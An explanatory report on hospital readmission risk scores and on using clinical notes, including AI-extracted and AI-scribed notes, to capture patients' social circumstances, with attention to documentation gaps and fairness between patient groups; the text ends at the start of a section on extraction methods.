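# Social circumstances found only in clinical notes as predictors of hospital readmission, and the fairness risks of using them

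## Readmission risk scores and where social circumstances are recorded

A hospital readmission is a return to the hospital soon after discharge. Hospitals in the United States and several other countries estimate each patient's chance of readmission within 30 days of discharge and give extra help to patients at high risk. The common formulas use diagnoses, laboratory values and earlier hospital visits. Housing, transportation and help at home also affect readmission, but doctors, nurses and social workers mostly record them in free text, which the formulas cannot use. Language models can now turn that text into coded values for every patient in a hospital, so predictions could include social circumstances. This creates a risk of unfairness because staff may write more about some groups of patients than others, and a model trained on the notes may then make more mistakes about patients whose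 notes leave things out.

### What counts as a readmission

Most American hospitals use the definition of readmission set by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public insurance program for people aged 65 or over and people with disabilities. Under the rules in CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, an unplanned return to the same or another acute care hospital within 30 days of discharge counts, whatever the diagnosis. Planned returns mostly do not count. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the impact of social determinants of health on predictive models*, describe how CMS identifies planned returns. CMS always treats transplant surgery, maintenance chemotherapy, rehabilitation and non-acute returns for scheduled procedures as planned. It never treats returns for acute illness or complications of care as planned.

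About 15% of patients return to the hospital within 30 days of an acute stay, according to Sharda, Sharma and colleagues (2025) in *The Role of Machine Learning in Predicting Hospital Readmissions*. Readmissions are hard on patients and expensive, and Medicare cuts its payments to hospitals with too many of them. It is cutting payments to 2,334 hospitals, or 80%, in fiscal year 2027, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*.

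Hospitals use a risk score to decide which patients get help that they cannot afford to give everyone. *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies* (2025) lists the typical help for a high-scoring patient: a clinic visit within seven days, a home nurse, phone calls about symptoms and remote monitoring. *Effectiveness of Transition Care Intervention Targeted to High-Risk Patients to Reduce Readmissions*, the protocol for a randomized trial of such care, uses a score to pick the participants. Clinicians could in principle choose by judgment, but studies have repeatedly found them poor at predicting who will return. *The Early HOSPITAL Score to Predict 30-Day Readmission Soon After Hospitalization* estimates that perhaps 30% of readmissions are preventable, which limits what any of this help can achieve.

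### LACE

Researchers usually compare new readmission models with two scores, LACE and HOSPITAL. Both are simple enough to calculate by hand, and one invented patient can illustrate them. Mr. R., 67, has heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). He was admitted through the emergency department and stayed five days. He had two other hospital admissions in the past year and one emergency visit in the past six months.

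LACE has four inputs, and its name is their initials.

| LACE input | Points | Mr. R. |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | One point per full day for stays of up to 3 days; 4 points for a stay of 4–6 days; 5 points for 7–13 days; 7 points for two weeks or longer | 4 |
| Acuity: emergency admission | Yes: 3 | 3 |
| Comorbidity (Charlson index, a weighted count of chronic diseases) | 0 to 3: same number of points; 4 or more: 5 | 5 |
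| Emergency visits in the previous six months | 0 to 3: same number of points; 4 or more: 4 | 1 |
| Total | 0 to 19 | 13 |

Mr. R. gets 5 points for comorbidity because heart failure and COPD each add 2 to the Charlson index, which brings him to 4.

van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues (2010), in *Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death*, built LACE from 4,812 patients whom 11 Ontario hospitals had discharged to the community. They collected 48 variables and offered them to a logistic regression, a formula that converts a weighted sum into a probability, using half of the patients. They then dropped variables one at a time until only strongly significant ones remained. Four survived. To get whole-number points, they divided each coefficient by the smallest one and rounded. The probability for a given total is 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score)), and their published risks imply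 that a is about −3.89 and b about 0.192. Each extra point therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.21. A score of 0 corresponds to a 2.0% risk and a score of 19 to 43.7%. Mr. R.'s 13 corresponds to 19.8%. The outcome here is death or unplanned readmission within 30 days, so the figure is slightly higher than a risk of readmission alone.

Living alone was one of the 48 variables, but it was not selected. Of the patients who died or were readmitted, 24.4% lived alone, compared with 23.3% of the others. This is evidence that recording only whether a patient lives alone adds little. It is weaker evidence about social circumstances in general, because the sample probably included few people in the worst circumstances. To join the study, patients had to have a telephone, give consent, be cognitively intact and not live in a nursing home. Almost 95% of those who joined could manage daily activities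 such as washing and dressing without help.

### HOSPITAL

The HOSPITAL score has seven inputs, and the acronym is a looser fit.

| HOSPITAL input | Points | Mr. R. |
|---|---|---|
| Hemoglobin below 12 g/dL at discharge | 1 | 1 (11.2) |
| Discharge from an oncology service | 2 | 0 |
| Sodium below 135 mmol/L at discharge | 1 | 0 (137) |
| Any coded procedure during the stay | 1 | 0 |
| Index admission type: urgent or emergency | 1 | 1 |
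| Admissions in the previous year | 0–1: 0; 2–5: 2; more than 5: 5 | 2 |
| Length of stay of five days or more | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 0 to 13 | 6 |

*International Validity of the "HOSPITAL" Score to Predict 30-day Potentially Avoidable Readmissions* (Donzé, Williams and colleagues, 2016) tested the score on 117,065 discharges from medical departments at nine hospitals in the United States, Canada, Israel and Switzerland. Potentially avoidable readmissions followed 5.8% of discharges in the low-risk group (0 to 4 points), 11.9% in the intermediate-risk group (5 or 6) and 22.8% in the high-risk group (7 or more). Mr. R. is in the intermediate-risk group.

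His 12% here is consistent with his 20% on LACE because the two scores predict different outcomes. Donzé and colleagues counted only potentially avoidable readmissions to the same hospital, as classified by an algorithm. The algorithm excludes foreseeable returns, such as those for chemotherapy or childbirth, and returns for a problem in an organ system that was not involved the first time. Comparing published scores therefore requires checking which outcome each one predicts.

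Donzé and colleagues say that socioeconomic and functional status might have improved the score, but they left both out to keep it short and easy to use. They also warn that the inputs are predictors, not targets for treatment. For example, doctors should not transfuse a patient with low hemoglobin to prevent a readmission. A social input can be different, since a hospital can at least try to arrange a ride for a patient who lacks transportation.

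Neither LACE nor HOSPITAL includes a social factor, meaning one social circumstance of one patient. Belouali, Bai and colleagues (2022) make this point about LACE in *Impact of social determinants of health on improving the LACE index*, and Obuobi, Chua and colleagues (2021) make it about HOSPITAL in *Social determinants of health and hospital readmissions*. Mr. R.'s totals would be 13 and 6 whether he had a paid-off house and a daughter who drove him to every appointment, or an eviction notice and no car.

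### The structured record, clinical notes and Z codes

Social determinants of health are the conditions in which people live, such as housing, income, transportation and social support, that affect their health. An electronic health record can hold them in its structured record, which has coded fields for diagnoses, laboratory values, dates and insurance, or in clinical notes, the free text that doctors, nurses and social workers write. A computer can calculate the LACE and HOSPITAL scores from the structured record alone, which is largely why hospitals like them.

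The structured record has codes for social circumstances, called Z codes, which are categories Z55 to Z65 of ICD-10-CM, the American version of the International Classification of Diseases. CMS's *Improving the Collection of Social Determinants of Health* (2023) lists them. Z55 covers education and literacy, Z56 employment, Z59 housing and economic circumstances, and Z60 the social environment. Z59 includes Z59.0 for homelessness, Z59.811 for people who have housing but risk losing it, and Z59.82 for transportation insecurity. The housing instability codes date from October 2021 and the transportation code from October 2022, so they will be missing from the training data of models built on older stays.

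According to CMS's *Using Z Codes*, any member of the care team may collect information about a patient's social circumstances, at any visit, and may record it in the problem list, the patient's history or a note. A professional coder usually assigns the codes later, after reading the record. For most diagnoses, the coder may rely only on documentation from the physician or other practitioner responsible for the diagnosis. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), the coding rules now in force, make an exception for social determinants, so a nurse's or social worker's note is enough. The same rules allow social codes only as secondary diagnoses, never as the main reason for a stay. The CMS sheet also restricts them to cases where the documentation specifies a problem or risk factor that influences the patient's health, so "lives alone"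 by itself would not qualify.

Here is an invented discharge note for Mr. R., with the coded fields for the same stay beside it.

| Discharge note (invented) | Coded fields for the same stay |
|---|---|
| 67-year-old man, came in through the ED short of breath, here five days. | Age 67; emergency admission; length of stay 5 days; insurance: Medicare |
| Heart failure, worse after he ran out of water pills. Also has COPD. | Diagnoses: heart failure; COPD |
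| Hemoglobin 11.2 and sodium 137 this morning. | Hemoglobin 11.2 g/dL; sodium 137 mmol/L |
| No car, and the bus no longer stops near him. Missed his last two clinic visits. | (nothing) |
| Two months behind on rent. Landlord wants him out by the 30th. | (nothing) |
| On his own since his wife died. Nobody to help with pills or daily weights. | (nothing) |
| Going home today. Cardiology in two weeks. | Discharge destination: home |

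A coder could have entered Z59.82 for the transportation, Z59.811 for the rent and probably a Z60 code for the lack of help. Nobody did in this record, which is common. In the Maryland data that Belouali and colleagues used, only 0.1% of patients had a homelessness code. The blank fields are identical to those of a patient with a secure lease and a large family nearby. The one coded field that touches on housing is also misleading, because "home" is correct on the day of discharge but may be wrong three weeks later, within the 30-day window.

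### Four measures of a risk model

A risk model is a formula or trained program that gives each patient a probability of an outcome. LACE and HOSPITAL are simple examples. People commonly judge such models by four measures.

| Measure | Definition | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | The chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen readmitted patient above a randomly chosen patient who was not readmitted; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | At 0.70, the readmitted patient has the higher score in 70 of 100 such pairs |
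| Calibration | Agreement between predicted and observed rates | Of 500 patients given a 20% risk, about 100 come back |
| False negative rate | The share of readmitted patients whom the model did not flag | 100 patients come back and the model flagged 73 of them: 27% |
| False positive rate | The share of patients not readmitted whom the model flagged | 1,000 patients stay out of the hospital and the model flagged 430 of them: 43% |

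Readmission scores have mediocre AUROCs, a measure many medical papers call the C statistic or simply AUC. Traditional regression models usually reach 0.63 to 0.65, according to Sharda and colleagues. LACE reached 0.684 when van Walraven and colleagues tested it on a million Ontario discharges, and HOSPITAL reached 0.72 in the international study. Results also vary between hospitals. *The HOSPITAL score and LACE index as predictors of 30 day readmission* (Robinson and Hudali, 2017) compared the two on 432 discharges in Springfield, Illinois, and found 0.75 for HOSPITAL and 0.58 for LACE. This is weak evidence that HOSPITAL is better, because only 35 of those discharges led to a readmission, and every patient was an emergency admission, so one of LACE's four inputs had the same value for everybody. A much larger comparison on Medicare patients nationwide, which Robinson and Hudali cite, found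 no significant difference.

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so halving every predicted probability leaves it unchanged but ruins the calibration. Calibration matters when a hospital uses the predicted probabilities themselves, for instance to plan how many home nurses it needs. LACE is fairly well calibrated. At a score of 10, the expected risk is 12.2%, and van Walraven and colleagues observed 14.5% in one half of their patients and 13.6% in the other. Too few patients scored above about 15 points for the observed rates there to mean much. The calibration that Donzé and colleagues report for HOSPITAL is nearly perfect, but they appear to have estimated the predicted risks from the same discharges they checked them against, which makes a good match much easier to get.

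False negative and false positive rates depend on the cutoff, the score at which a patient is flagged. The table's false negative rate of 27% and false positive rate of 43% come from the Maryland study, in which Belouali and colleagues fitted a regression to LACE's four inputs and chose the cutoff that best balanced the two kinds of error. Fewer than one in five of the patients flagged at that cutoff were readmitted. At the more usual cutoff, a LACE score of 10 or more, counts from the same study give a false negative rate of 45% and a false positive rate of 25%. A hospital with few nurses to send out may prefer this stricter cutoff, but it will then miss nearly half of the patients who return.

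### An invented hospital

Real datasets rarely show how many patients have a given social problem, because the only evidence is the patient record, which is incomplete. The worked examples from here on therefore use an invented hospital. It has 10,000 discharges in a year, each of a different patient, with 8,000 patients in group A and 2,000 in group B. These could be any two groups that a hospital ought to compare, such as patients of different races or with different first languages. Unstable housing affects 4% of group A and 10% of group B, and in both groups 25% of the unstably housed patients are readmitted within 30 days.

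| Invented hospital | Discharges | Unstably housed | Of these, readmitted within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 320 (4%) | 80 |
| Group B | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 50 |
| Both | 10,000 | 520 (5.2%) | 130 |

Unstable housing is two and a half times as common in group B as in group A, but most unstably housed patients are in group A because it is four times as large. The counts cover all patients with unstable housing, whether or not hospital staff asked about it or recorded it.

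## Finding out which social circumstances are recorded, and for whom

### Why the coded fields stay empty

Mr. R.'s coded fields for transportation, rent and help at home were blank because social facts are easier to type into a note than to code. A nurse can type "no car" in a few seconds, but to code it she has to open a questionnaire or a problem list and find the right entry, and many record systems have no standard place for it. *Assessing the Availability of Data on Social and Behavioral Determinants* (2019), a study of a Maryland health system, reports that few providers have adopted standard formats for social data, so staff put it in free text, where it is slow to retrieve. *Social Determinants of Health Documentation in Structured and Unstructured Clinical Data* (2023) found that clinicians treating people with diabetes also often described a patient's social life in their notes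 without copying it to the structured field.

The software also affects what staff enter. *Assessing the capture of sociodemographic information in electronic medical records* (Abulibdeh, Tu and colleagues, 2025) found that how often Canadian family-practice records included marital status or occupation varied significantly with the company that made the software. Only 1.4% of the records included race. *An examination of the availability and characteristics of social needs data* (Hatef, Kitchen and colleagues, 2026) found that documentation of social needs was inconsistent across different parts of the record, even within one health system, Johns Hopkins Medicine.

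Screening every patient on a ward takes staff time, and acutely ill people often leave questionnaires blank. Others answer but withhold details because they are ashamed of owing rent or worry about who will see the answer. A nurse who has looked after such a patient for three days may hear the truth in passing. She will probably write it as a sentence, because a checkbox can't record a detail like "the bus no longer stops near him."

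Hospitals also had little financial reason to have coders look for social circumstances. Medicare pays for most hospital stays at a fixed rate that depends on the diagnoses, and for years no social code changed that rate. By CMS's count, 1.59% of people with traditional Medicare had any Z code on a claim in 2019, up from 1.31% in 2016. Those figures predate the codes for housing instability and transportation, but they show how rarely Z codes were used before then.

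CMS has since begun to pay hospitals more for some stays with housing codes. From October 2023 it treated homelessness as a "complication or comorbidity", a secondary diagnosis that can move a stay into a better-paid category. Its payment rule for fiscal year 2025, which took effect in October 2024, gave the same status to seven codes for inadequate or unstable housing, including Z59.811, the code that fits Mr. R. If nothing else in his record counted as a complication, entering that code would have raised the payment for his stay. The codes for his lack of transportation and help would not have raised it.

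Hospitals have the most financial reason to look for unstable housing in patients with few other illnesses. One complication is usually enough to reach the better-paid category, so coding the housing of a patient who already has another complication usually brings no extra payment. In training data that span October 2024, housing codes will probably also become more common after that date, even if patients' housing did not change.

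In 2018, Canada's national health data agency began requiring hospitals to code homelessness. According to Richard (2025), *Opportunities to Enhance Coding of Homelessness in Canadian Hospital Administrative Data*, the number of identified cases then more than doubled, but hospitals still missed 25% of cases.

In 2024, Medicare's quality reporting program in the United States made hospitals report what share of their adult inpatients they had screened for social problems and what share of those screened had one. *Evaluating associations between social risks and health care utilization* (2024) lists housing, food, transportation and utilities among the required topics. CMS dropped both measures in August 2025, saying their costs outweighed their benefits. Hospitals may still screen, but one with complete screening data for 2024 may have much less for 2026.

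### How much the notes add

Navathe, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Hospital readmission and social risk factors identified from physician notes*, measured how much is missing from the coded fields. They studied 93,606 admissions of 49,319 patients with cardiovascular disease at five hospitals in one Massachusetts health system, from 2011 to 2013. They looked for seven characteristics: poor social support, unstable housing, depression, drug abuse, alcohol abuse, tobacco use and fall risk. They searched billing codes, then the rest of the structured record, then physicians' notes, which they analyzed with software. At each stage they recalculated how common each characteristic was and how strongly it was associated with readmission.

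Codes and structured fields showed poor social support in 0.4% of admissions. Adding the notes raised this to 16.0%. It also raised the share of admissions with recorded fall risk by 24 percentage points and the share with recorded tobacco use by 15.

The characteristics were also associated with readmission after adjustment for patients' demographic and clinical differences. The baseline readmission rate was 18.6%, compared with 24.5% for patients with unstable housing, 20.6% for those with depression, 20.2% for those with drug abuse and 20.0% for those with poor social support. The difference from baseline is large for unstable housing but only 1.4 points for poor social support, so a hospital can identify forty times as many patients with poor social support and still learn fairly little about who will be readmitted.

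Adding the notes also reversed one result. With codes and structured fields alone, Navathe and colleagues found that poor social support seemed to protect patients from readmission, but with the notes included it became a risk factor. The first analysis had counted patients with unrecorded poor support as well supported, but this explains little of the apparent protection. These patients were only about 16% of the comparison group and were readmitted only slightly more often than the rest, so they can have raised its readmission rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The patients coded as having poor support, who accounted for fewer than 400 admissions, must themselves have had a low readmission rate, which made them a poor guide to the many patients without a social code. Perhaps staff coded poor support mainly when they had already arranged a nursing home or home care, and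 with so few admissions chance may have contributed too.

The data are old, come from one health system and cover one group of diseases. They also predate the Z codes, which American hospitals began to use in October 2015. The 16.0% could be too low, because the software read physicians' notes, while nurses and social workers write down many social facts. It could also be too high if the software misread some notes.

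### Whose circumstances staff write down

A documentation gap is a difference between groups in how often staff write down a circumstance that is present. Namneet Sandhu and colleagues at the University of Calgary looked for differences in recording across 10,659 admissions to four Calgary hospitals from 2017 to 2022. The *International Journal of Population Data Science* published the study in 2026 and summarizes it in *Are hospitals capturing Social Determinants of Health in patient health records?* The team checked nine variables: marital status, homelessness, living alone, employment, financial strain, gender identity, ethnicity, immigrant status and refugee status. Staff recorded marital status most often, followed by homelessness and living alone. Refugee status, immigrant status and ethnicity were among the least recorded.

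Staff recorded more about the social circumstances of older patients, patients with longer stays and patients with more chronic conditions. A long stay gives staff more days to ask questions and write notes, and they need to know who is at home to plan a frail 85-year-old's discharge. A 30-year-old who leaves after one night may have equally serious housing trouble that nobody asks about. Length of stay and chronic disease are already inputs to LACE, so the mere presence of a social fact in the notes partly duplicates information in the score.

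In *Assessing Social Determinants of Health and Impacts on Health Outcomes*, Rikard, Kim and colleagues used text analysis on the complete records of nearly 16,000 patients at the University of Virginia to find any social, economic or environmental need that staff had documented in the 12 months before an admission. Documented needs predicted later admissions better than age, sex or place of residence did, and they were the strongest predictor of emergency admissions. But the study has a similar problem, because patients who visit often have more notes in which staff could record a need, and they are also more likely to return. The regression adjusted for severity of illness and discharge destination but not for earlier visits, so it cannot separate the effect of a need from the effect of frequent visits. Rikard and colleagues did not compare recording between racial or language groups, so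 their results do not show whether staff record needs less often for some of these groups.

The evidence on race comes from home care. In *Documentation of social determinants of health across individuals*, Hobensack, Scharp and colleagues (2025) analyzed notes from 86,866 episodes of care that one large New York agency provided to 65,693 patients from 2015 to 2017. They counted mentions of six kinds of circumstance: physical surroundings, social environment, housing and finances, trouble getting enough food, access to care, and schooling and literacy. Nurses and other staff documented these circumstances more often for Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, Hispanic, multiracial and Native American patients than for White patients.

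Notes therefore mention social circumstances more often for minority patients. These counts cannot show whether staff overlook such problems in minority patients, because the problems are probably not equally common in each group. In the invented hospital, suppose staff record unstable housing for 70% of the affected patients in group A and 40% of those in group B. A larger share of group B could still have a mention if unstable housing is much more common in that group.

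| Invented hospital | Unstably housed | Written down | Not written down | Share of all the group's patients with a note of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (8,000) | 320 | 224 (70%) | 96 | 2.8% |
| Group B (2,000) | 200 | 80 (40%) | 120 | 4.0% |
| Both (10,000) | 520 | 304 (58%) | 216 | 3.0% |

Staff record unstable housing more often in group B, as in the home-care study, but they miss 60% of the affected patients there and only 30% in group A. The true rate in B is two and a half times the rate in A, while the recorded rate is less than one and a half times as high. Hobensack and colleagues' result could occur with a gap in recording like this one, no gap, or a gap in the other direction.

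When a note doesn't mention a social factor, its value is "unspecified", which doesn't mean the factor is absent. Among patients whose housing is unspecified, the share who are unstably housed also differs between the groups, at 96 of 7,776 in group A (1 in 81) and 120 of 1,920 in group B (1 in 16). A model that treats "unspecified" as "stably housed" is therefore wrong about five times as often for these patients in group B, and it will tend to underestimate the readmission risk of those it misclassifies.

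Over-recording in group B would have the opposite effect. Suppose staff recorded unstable housing for all 200 affected patients in B and for 100 others whose housing was stable, perhaps because they copied old notes forward or made assumptions from patients' addresses. The recorded rate would then be 15% instead of 10%, and a third of the patients with a recorded problem would not have it. If stably housed patients are readmitted less often, the model would tend to overestimate the risk for those 100 patients. Group B would have more false alarms instead of more missed patients, and some help would go to people who did not need it.

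According to Richard, two-thirds of the Canadian patients whom hospitals coded as homeless under the 2018 rule were not homeless at the time, although their records documented past homelessness. The same rule also missed a quarter of the cases of homelessness.

### AI tools that transcribe visits and draft notes

All of this assumes that a person decides what goes in the note. More and more clinicians use AI scribes, which record the conversation, transcribe it and draft a note for the clinician to correct. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual checkups at two academic health systems in eastern Massachusetts. Notes drafted by AI scribes averaged 13,629 characters, against 7,932 for notes that clinicians wrote without a scribe in the same period, and they documented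 more psychiatric symptoms. But clinicians entered a depression code at 9% of the visits with an AI scribe and 12% of those without. Part of that difference probably comes from the patients, since slightly fewer in the AI group had a depression code in the previous two years. After adjustment, the odds that the clinician coded depression, prescribed an antidepressant or made a behavioral health referral were still 17% lower with the AI scribe.

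Castro and colleagues studied symptoms, not social circumstances. If housing and transportation follow the same pattern, AI scribes will increase the number of social facts recorded in free text but not in codes, which would make notes an even more important source. Notes from 2026 would also not be comparable with the 2022 notes on which a hospital may have trained its model.

Longer notes can still leave things out. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences drafted by an AI scribe and found an omission rate of 3.45% and a rate of invented content of 1.47%. Omissions are also harder to catch, because a clinician can see a false sentence in the note but has to remember the conversation to notice a missing one. A remark about the bus at the end of a visit about heart failure seems easy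 to omit. Kaiser Permanente's *How ambient AI can help identify patient social needs* acknowledges that a scribe built only to produce notes quickly may overlook social context, but argues that one set up to look for it could record more than clinicians do now. It gives no figures for either claim.

Scribe software can also make transcription errors, and it may make more of them for some patients than for others. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Decoding disparities*, using recordings of nurses' home visits in New York. They chose ten long, clear recordings, five with Black patients and five with White patients, and research assistants transcribed the patients' 860 utterances by hand. The team then compared the hand transcripts with the output of four speech recognition programs, using the word error rate. This is 100 × (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of words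 the program replaced with others, D the number it dropped, I the number it added and N the number of words in the hand transcript.

| Program | Median word error rate, Black patients | Median word error rate, White patients | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's general program | 50% | 33% | 0.016 |
| Amazon's medical program | 54% | 37% | 0.0012 |
| OpenAI's Whisper | 75% | 72% | 0.66 |

The fourth program, Meta's Wav2Vec, did so badly for everyone that the team dropped it from the later analysis. The gap between Amazon's figures is large, but it is based on five people in each group, so one or two speakers who were hard to transcribe could account for much of it. The gap also reversed for names, such as those of medicines and places, where both Amazon programs made more mistakes when the patient was White. The overall result is more credible because Koenecke and colleagues, whom Zolnoori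 and colleagues cite, had earlier found that commercial systems had nearly double the error rate for African American speakers.

The word error rate is a crude measure here because it counts all words equally. Dropping "no" from "I have no car" reverses the meaning, but it gives the same 25% error rate as dropping three "um"s from a twelve-word sentence, which leaves the meaning intact. Errors may be especially common in social facts, since patients often give them in short answers. Amazon's general program, the most accurate of the four, had an average error rate of 86% on utterances of under five words and 37% on those of more than eleven, mainly because it assigned short replies to the wrong speaker.

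These programs date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are probably more accurate, but that does not mean the gap between groups has closed. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) criticizes studies of AI scribes for mentioning dialects and accents as a caveat when they could measure the difference. Scribes may also narrow the documentation gap. Zolnoori and colleagues cite research in which up to half of the risk factors that patients and nurses discussed never reached the record, and a program that transcribes the whole conversation could capture more of them for every group. The net effect depends on whether clinicians' selective writing or the program's transcription errors do more damage, and a hospital can only find out by checking its own notes.

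### Auditing the record

A hospital can measure its documentation gap by comparing what patients tell an interviewer with what staff wrote about the same patients. Reading charts alone will not do it. In the invented hospital, a chart review would find unstable housing in 2.8% of group A and 4.0% of group B, and the reviewer might well conclude that staff pay closer attention to group B. The audit needs these steps:

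1. **Sample by group, and sample enough.** The useful comparison is among patients who have the problem, and they are few. To reach about 50 unstably housed patients in each group, the invented hospital has to interview 1,250 patients in A and 500 in B. If it finds notes of the problem for 35 of the 50 in A and 20 of the 50 in B, the gap is 30 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 49. Interviewing 200 in each group would turn up about 8 affected patients in A, too few to conclude anything. A hospital that cannot afford 1,750 interviews could start with a more common circumstance, such as living alone.

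2. **Ask the patients before discharge.** Interviewers should use the same questions for everyone, in the patient's own language and in private. They should pass urgent problems to a social worker right away, and the auditors should then leave out any note that resulted from the interview. Otherwise the audit will improve the records it is trying to measure.

3. **Read the charts without seeing the answers.** Two readers should go through all the notes from the stay, including those of nurses and social workers, and mark who wrote each statement and when. A model that runs at discharge can only use what staff had written by then. The readers' agreement needs care, because most notes contain no social problem. If each reader flags one note in 100 and they flag different notes, they agree on 98 of the 100 and have not agreed on a single problem. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by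 chance, is about zero in that case. In the diabetes study the two reviewers agreed on at least 98% of notes in every domain, yet kappa was as low as 0.21.

4. **Calculate two shares for each group.** One is the share of patients reporting the problem whose notes mention it. A difference here is the documentation gap. The other is the share of patients with the problem in their notes who confirm it in the interview. A low figure here means over-recording, or notes that are out of date.

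The groups need checking too, because hospitals usually take them from the structured record. Martin, D'Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Social Determinants of Health from Inpatient Electronic Medical Records*, found that more than twice as many Calgary inpatients had a language barrier recorded in their notes as in the structured data. An audit that relied on the coded field would put many of those patients in the wrong group. They also found that 12% of the patients recorded in the notes as living alone were listed with a partner in the structured data. Some of those partners may be in nursing homes, and some entries may be out of date. The interviewer can find out by asking.

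Interviews with patients also miss some circumstances. Someone who is afraid to tell a nurse about an eviction may be just as afraid to tell an interviewer, and the eviction will then be missing from both the notes and the interview. The audit will therefore overestimate how complete the notes are, most of all in whichever group has the most reason to be afraid.

When the audit finds a gap, the hospital should compare patients with similar lengths of stay before deciding on a cause. If group B's patients leave sooner, a short set of questions at admission may help more than retraining the staff. If the gap persists among patients with similar stays, the hospital can compare wards, types of note, and visits with and without an interpreter. A hospital that introduces an AI scribe should repeat the audit afterward. If patients agree to let the hospital keep the recordings for a while, the auditors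 can check whether a missing fact was never spoken, misheard or left out of the draft.

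## Extracting social circumstances from notes and checking the result

Extraction turns the statements in a patient's notes into coded values that a risk model can use. For example, it would turn "Landlord wants him out by the 30th" in Mr. R.'s discharge note into a housing field with the value "at risk". Recent language models do this well on published test sets, but most of those sets are small and contain far more social statements than ordinary notes do. So a hospital has to decide exactly what to extract and then build its own test set.

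### Factors, values and note types

Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, interviewed social workers, resource specialists and oncologists to find factors that affect care but are rarely in the structured record. They chose employment, housing, transportation, parental status, relationship status and social support. Parental status can matter for their patients, who had cancer, because a parent of small children may struggle to attend weeks of radiotherapy, but it would be much less useful for patients like Mr. R. The best candidates for a readmission model are factors that could plausibly lead to readmission within 30 days and that staff mention often enough for the hospital to test the extraction.

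Each factor needs a fixed list of values and a ruling on the cases that annotators will argue about. A list for Mr. R.'s hospital could look like this:

| Factor | Allowed values | A disputed case and its ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Stable, at risk, homeless, unspecified | Living in a motel: homeless |
| Transportation | Adequate, lacking, unspecified | "Doesn't drive" and nothing else: unspecified, since someone may drive him |
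| Help at home | Available, none, unspecified | "Lives alone" and nothing else: unspecified |
| Living situation | Alone, with others, in a facility, unspecified | Own apartment with a daily aide: alone |

Every list includes "unspecified" so that the model doesn't have to choose between "stable" and "homeless" when a note doesn't mention housing. Living alone and having no help are separate factors because many people who live alone have family nearby who can help. *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* (Wang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Boston health system Mass General Brigham, also separates the two.

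The hospital must also choose whether to process whole notes or only the social history section, a short paragraph in many doctors' notes on the patient's home life, work, smoking and drinking. Nearly everything in this section is relevant, but *Improving Social Determinants of Health Documentation in French EHRs* (2025) found that extracting from it alone would miss 123 of 665 annotated social facts (18.5%) in 400 complete notes from Nantes University Hospital, mostly because some notes had no such section.

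However, the Nantes team trained their model only on social history sections, and when it was run on complete notes, the share of its findings that were correct fell from 85% to 42%, on average across the factors. Guevara and colleagues point out that notes by nurses and social workers, which hold many of the social facts, often lack a social history section. A hospital should therefore process complete notes of every type, using a model it has tested on complete notes.

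### Annotation rules and the test set

A test set is a sample of notes that people have labeled by hand, so that the hospital can compare the extraction with their answers. The annotators need rules for statements that mention a problem the patient does not currently have. These invented sentences show the usual complications:

| Sentence in a note | Complication | Housing value |
|---|---|---|
| "Denies any trouble with housing." | Negation | Stable |
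| "Homeless in 2019, has had his own apartment since." | Past problem | Stable |
| "Brother was evicted last month." | Relative's problem | Unspecified |
| "If he can't go back to the apartment, look for a shelter bed." | Possibility | Unspecified |
| "May be sleeping at a friend's place?" | Uncertainty | Unspecified, with a mark for follow-up |

The rule about past problems matters in practice because Canadian coders often mistook past homelessness for current homelessness. Wang and colleagues found that o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, sometimes identified a social factor correctly but mistook an old circumstance for a current one.

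Two people should label the same notes independently, compare their answers and settle any differences with a third person. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement. Their annotators reached 0.95 on broad factors such as housing, 0.84 on 23 detailed values, and 0.78 when they also had to mark time, person, possibility and uncertainty. They disagreed, for example, about whether an application for public housing counts as living in it. If careful people disagree this often, the extraction can't be expected to score perfectly, and the hospital should be suspicious of a test that gives a near-perfect score.

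Billing codes cannot replace the annotators. *Social Determinants of Health Prediction for ICD-9 Code with Reasoning Models* (Khan, Landes and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's output with the social codes a hospital had assigned and found an exact match in 48.9% of admissions. After an annotator added the codes that the notes supported but the hospital had left out, 72.2% matched, so much of the model's apparent error came from incomplete coding.

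The hospital also has to set the test notes aside before anyone writes keywords or prompts. Otherwise people will adjust the system until it handles those notes, and its score will overstate how well it handles other notes.

Three measures summarize the comparison. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the true statements that the extraction finds. Precision is the share of its findings that are true. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is closer to the lower of the two. For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 give an F1 of 0.64. Micro-F1 pools the results for all factors, so common factors dominate it. Macro-F1 is the average of each factor's F1, so a rare factor such as homelessness counts as much as a common one such as marital status.

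### Rules, fine-tuning or a prompt

A rule-based program, such as Moonstone, an older tool for finding social risks in notes, searches for words and patterns that people have listed in advance. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing language model's parameters on annotated notes until its answers resemble the annotators' labels. Prompting gives a general language model written instructions, sometimes with worked examples, without changing its parameters.

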